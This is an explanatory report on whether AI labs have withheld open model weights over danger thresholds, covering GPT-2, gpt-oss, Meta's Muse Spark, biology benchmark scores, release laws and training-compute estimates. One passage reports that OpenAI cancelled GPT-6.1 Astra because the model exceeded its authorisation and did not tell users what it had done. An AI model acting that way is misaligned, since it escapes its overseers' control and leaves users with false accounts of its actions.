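No lab is known to have withheld a model's weights solely because the model crossed a danger threshold. The closest case is Meta, which kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 after rating it high risk in chemistry and biology, though it also had commercial reasons. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks for safety tests, then released it. None of the main laws now in force requires an outsider to confirm a lab's finding that a model is below a danger threshold before release, and gpt-oss was probably too small to be covered by the strictest of them.

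### What a blocked release would tell us

If a genuine danger threshold stopped one in five planned open releases, three releases in a row would still pass it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). A sham threshold would let all three through every time. Three releases without a block are therefore only weak evidence that a threshold is a sham.

A single blocked release would be much more informative, but only if the threshold was the reason. A company may also hold back weights to protect its sales or because the model isn't ready, and it has an incentive to cite safety instead because that makes it look better.

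### GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold weights came years before it had a safety framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

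Commercial interest explains little of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2, because it had no commercial language model to protect. Some critics suspected it of seeking publicity. OpenAI had not set a capability threshold for withholding the model, so outsiders couldn't tell what would make it safe to publish. Two graduate students released their own reproduction of it in August 2019, which left OpenAI with little to gain by waiting longer.

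### OpenAI's two delays in 2025

OpenAI planned to release its open model by the end of June 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed it until later in the summer for a technical reason unrelated to danger. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduces his post, which says the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing".

The second delay was about safety. On 11 July, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He gave no new date. He added that weights can't be pulled back once they are out, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, called it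 phenomenal but warned that "This one can't be deprecated" (retired). gpt-oss came out on 5 August.

The safety explanation is fairly credible. OpenAI did a lot of unusual testing that summer. It was also about to launch ChatGPT agent and treat it as High capability in biology, so it had good reason to recheck a model it could never withdraw once released.

The delay may also have had a commercial motive. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips presented it as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep pace with Chinese open models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, one of the strongest of those models, on the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model, though no evidence has emerged that this was a reason for the delay.

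In either case, OpenAI delayed the model rather than withholding it. This is good evidence that safety tests could delay a launch, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what result would have cancelled this one.

### Closed models that stayed closed

OpenAI has since treated several models as High or Critical, and Google's Deep Think reached an alert threshold. Neither company had planned to publish those models' weights, so the findings didn't stop an open release. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google was known to have said that it withheld a model's weights because of a capability finding. Anthropic has never released any weights, so its thresholds have had no open release to block.

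OpenAI cancelled the launch of a closed model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. This is evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety. But the problem was how the model behaved, not how much harm it could help someone do, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

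In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported growing alarm inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 央广网, adds that some employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it had recently delayed part of a model's training, but also that keeping a model inside the company doesn't guarantee it is safe.

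### Muse Spark

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model on 8 April. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the launch as a pivot away from the company's open-source strategy.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 framework, rates a model as high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a listed catastrophic scenario. Meta may deploy such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". When considering an open release, Meta must also train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the most the model could do, and assess the safeguards against attackers who can train it further. Further training easily removes refusals, so a high-risk rating makes an open release very hard to justify.

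Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model as high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, because Meta couldn't rule out that it would contribute substantially to an attack. Meta reduced the rating to "moderate or lower" by adding refusals and systems that detect persistent misuse and track users' activity over long periods. The monitoring works only on Meta's servers. At first, Meta offered the model only through its own products, without an API.

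Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* gives this as the reason the model stayed closed. If that is right, Muse Spark is the best example so far of a lab withholding weights from the public because of its own capability finding.

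According to Meta's report, its assessment left out malicious fine-tuning because the company assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. Meta had therefore apparently decided on a closed launch before it finished the tests. The early warning Wang describes could explain that decision, but so could business reasons.

Meta was spending billions to rebuild its AI group, and Fortune (2025) notes that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy it. Mark Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that it might not be safe to open-source a model if capabilities changed significantly. The safety explanation is more believable because he stated this condition two years before Meta invoked it. But the condition was vague enough that Meta could have invoked it whatever its reason for changing course.

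Meta could have made a marginal-risk argument for publishing Muse Spark, saying that attackers already had an open model just as good. On Meta's tests of the obstacles to a real biological attack, an open model that Meta doesn't name scored 56.3% and Muse Spark 50.0%. The two tied at 92.0% on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 66.7% to 53.3% on chemical threats. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, which suggests either that its absolute threshold mattered or that it wasn't eager to publish.

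### Would another lab's threshold have stopped Gemma 4?

Meta has run three of SecureBio's biology tests on Muse Spark and on open models from OpenAI and Google, and gives the results in separate reports. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Experts | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 47.4 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
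| Virology | 22.0 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 49.7 |

Gemma 4 31B scores less than seven points below Muse Spark on every test, and less than two points below on human pathogens. Google published Gemma's weights the week before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

Gemma 4 may still be much less dangerous. Meta also based its rating of Muse Spark on tasks using laboratory software and on tests of practical attack planning, and a small model might do far worse on these. The test set-ups may also have differed between reports. But the scores are close enough that the same model might be rated differently under Google's thresholds and Meta's, and Google has published no CBRN result for Gemma 4 that would settle the question.

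### Has a lab published a model above its own threshold?

There is no confirmed case. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was below High, and Google has named no danger level that any Gemma model reached.

Meta later published the weights of Muse Glimmer but withheld those of Muse Spark, a larger and stronger model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* explains that the smaller model was trained partly to match the probabilities Muse Spark gave to each possible next token. Copying a high-risk model in this way could in principle pass on some of its dangerous knowledge, though Meta rated Muse Glimmer's own risks as moderate or lower. Withholding the stronger model is consistent with conditional openness, but also with wanting to attract developers without giving away the company's best product.

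Muse Spark Open, the much larger model that Meta published in October, is a harder case. If it is close to the original Muse Spark, it may well have been high risk before safeguards. Meta says that it added safety training and that the model passed its release criteria. Those statements would be consistent with the framework if Meta had removed the dangerous abilities themselves or shown that the safeguards survive further training, but not if the safety training only taught the model to refuse.

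Meta's framework calls for an updated safety report when a closed model becomes open, so outsiders know to look for the model's rating before safeguards and the results after Meta's attempt to make it dangerous.

The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. If Meta published 1.2 and withheld 1.3 because of a stated test result, that would be much clearer evidence that a threshold had stopped a release than anything so far.

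### The pressure to publish

OpenAI promised an open model soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was free to download and nearly as good as OpenAI's best reasoning model, and Altman conceded that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. By the time gpt-oss was ready for its safety tests, OpenAI had announced it and postponed it twice, so rating it High would have been embarrassing as well as expensive.

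The US government wanted such releases too. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published 13 days before gpt-oss came out, said America needed leading open models, which could become global standards. The plan left release decisions to developers. It asked CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks but didn't make open releases depend on the results.

This pressure has since grown. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States will cede the field to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg objects to labs that train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He worries more about a few people controlling a very capable system than about many people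 having one.

None of this proves that anyone manipulated a test result. But a company is more likely to count a borderline result as a pass when it has promised a model, its government wants the model, and its rivals are already releasing theirs. An outside decision-maker would be most useful in that situation.

### Who could overrule a lab?

Inside the companies, the people who approve a release are also responsible for the product. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer must approve each deployment of a frontier model, and he also leads the group that builds these models. Meta's board oversees compliance, and OpenAI's board can reverse its chief executive's decisions. Outside reviewers such as METR can only advise.

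Several laws now apply to the most powerful models, but they mostly require developers to do their own assessments and describe them.

| Law or body | Main duties or powers | Must an outsider verify a below-threshold finding before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents | No; they must say how far they used outside evaluators |
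| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Developers of models with systemic risk test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Not under the Act itself; a voluntary code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits from 2028 | Not before 2028 |
| CAISI and the UK's AISI | Test models when developers give them access, or once the weights are public | No; testing is voluntary and neither can block a release |

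California's SB 53 gives a safety framework some legal force. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer can comply by following a permissive framework, and the frameworks leave the final judgment to the developers' own executives. A penalty after an open release can't bring the weights back, and $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size.

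The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. The European Commission can run its own evaluations of a general-purpose model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A withdrawal order would work on a closed model, but with an open-weight model it would only stop the developer from distributing more copies. People could still run the copies they already had.

The voluntary code that accompanies the Act comes closest to requiring outside verification. Signatories, including OpenAI and Google, agree to have independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign. The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but a developer could use it repeatedly, so that small updates add up to a large change without outside testing.

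The Act's lighter documentation rules for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

Illinois's audits could add a check that the other state laws lack, depending on what the auditor examines. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures would reveal skipped tests, but not tests that were too easy. An audit done a year after the weights are released can improve only later release decisions.

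### Was gpt-oss big enough for the EU's rules?

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of operations for gpt-oss-120b, but it reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, which is enough to estimate the number.

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the training took about 7.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Nvidia advertises a top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for the H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the top speed is a reasonable guess:

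7.6 × 10^9 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 30% of the EU's figure. The result depends on the guesses, so it helps to vary them.

| Assumptions | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit precision, 40% of top speed | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| 16-bit precision, 100% of top speed | 7.5 × 10^24 | 75% |
| 8-bit precision, 40% of top speed | 6.0 × 10^24 | 60% |
| 8-bit precision, 67% of top speed | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100% |

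Only the last row reaches the line, and large training runs rarely get that close to a chip's top speed.

A different method gives an even lower estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters, and OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions" of tokens. At 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 6% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. To reach the threshold, OpenAI would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ partly because mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips inefficiently, and because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers.

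The 2.1 million hours may leave out some computation that counts under the Act, such as later training or the creation of training data. gpt-oss-120b was still very probably below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, because on the main estimate the omitted computation would have to be more than twice what OpenAI reported to bring the total up to that threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, but the developer then has no automatic duty before release.

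California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 33 times the main estimate for gpt-oss. Gemma 4 31B is probably also below both the California and EU thresholds. To reach the EU threshold, it would have needed about 54 trillion training tokens, nearly four times the 14 trillion that Google reported for the largest Gemma 3 model.

Training compute was once a fair guide to danger, but small models keep improving, and a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one through distillation. Rules based on compute therefore tend to miss the models that labs publish, and are more likely to cover very large ones such as Muse Spark Open.

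### Testing before publication

A government institute could check a below-threshold finding without new science. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, but they had no power to delay the release. Neither institute was among the three outside reviewers of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tests.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting American labs cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, the labs would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs want this legal protection, so they would have a reason to accept the evaluation.

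The schedule could undermine the evaluation, because a lab that must publish a model every year, say, needs one to pass every year. The evaluator would have to be free to fail a model without the lab losing its protection. A lab that didn't want the protection could still publish based on its own assessment.
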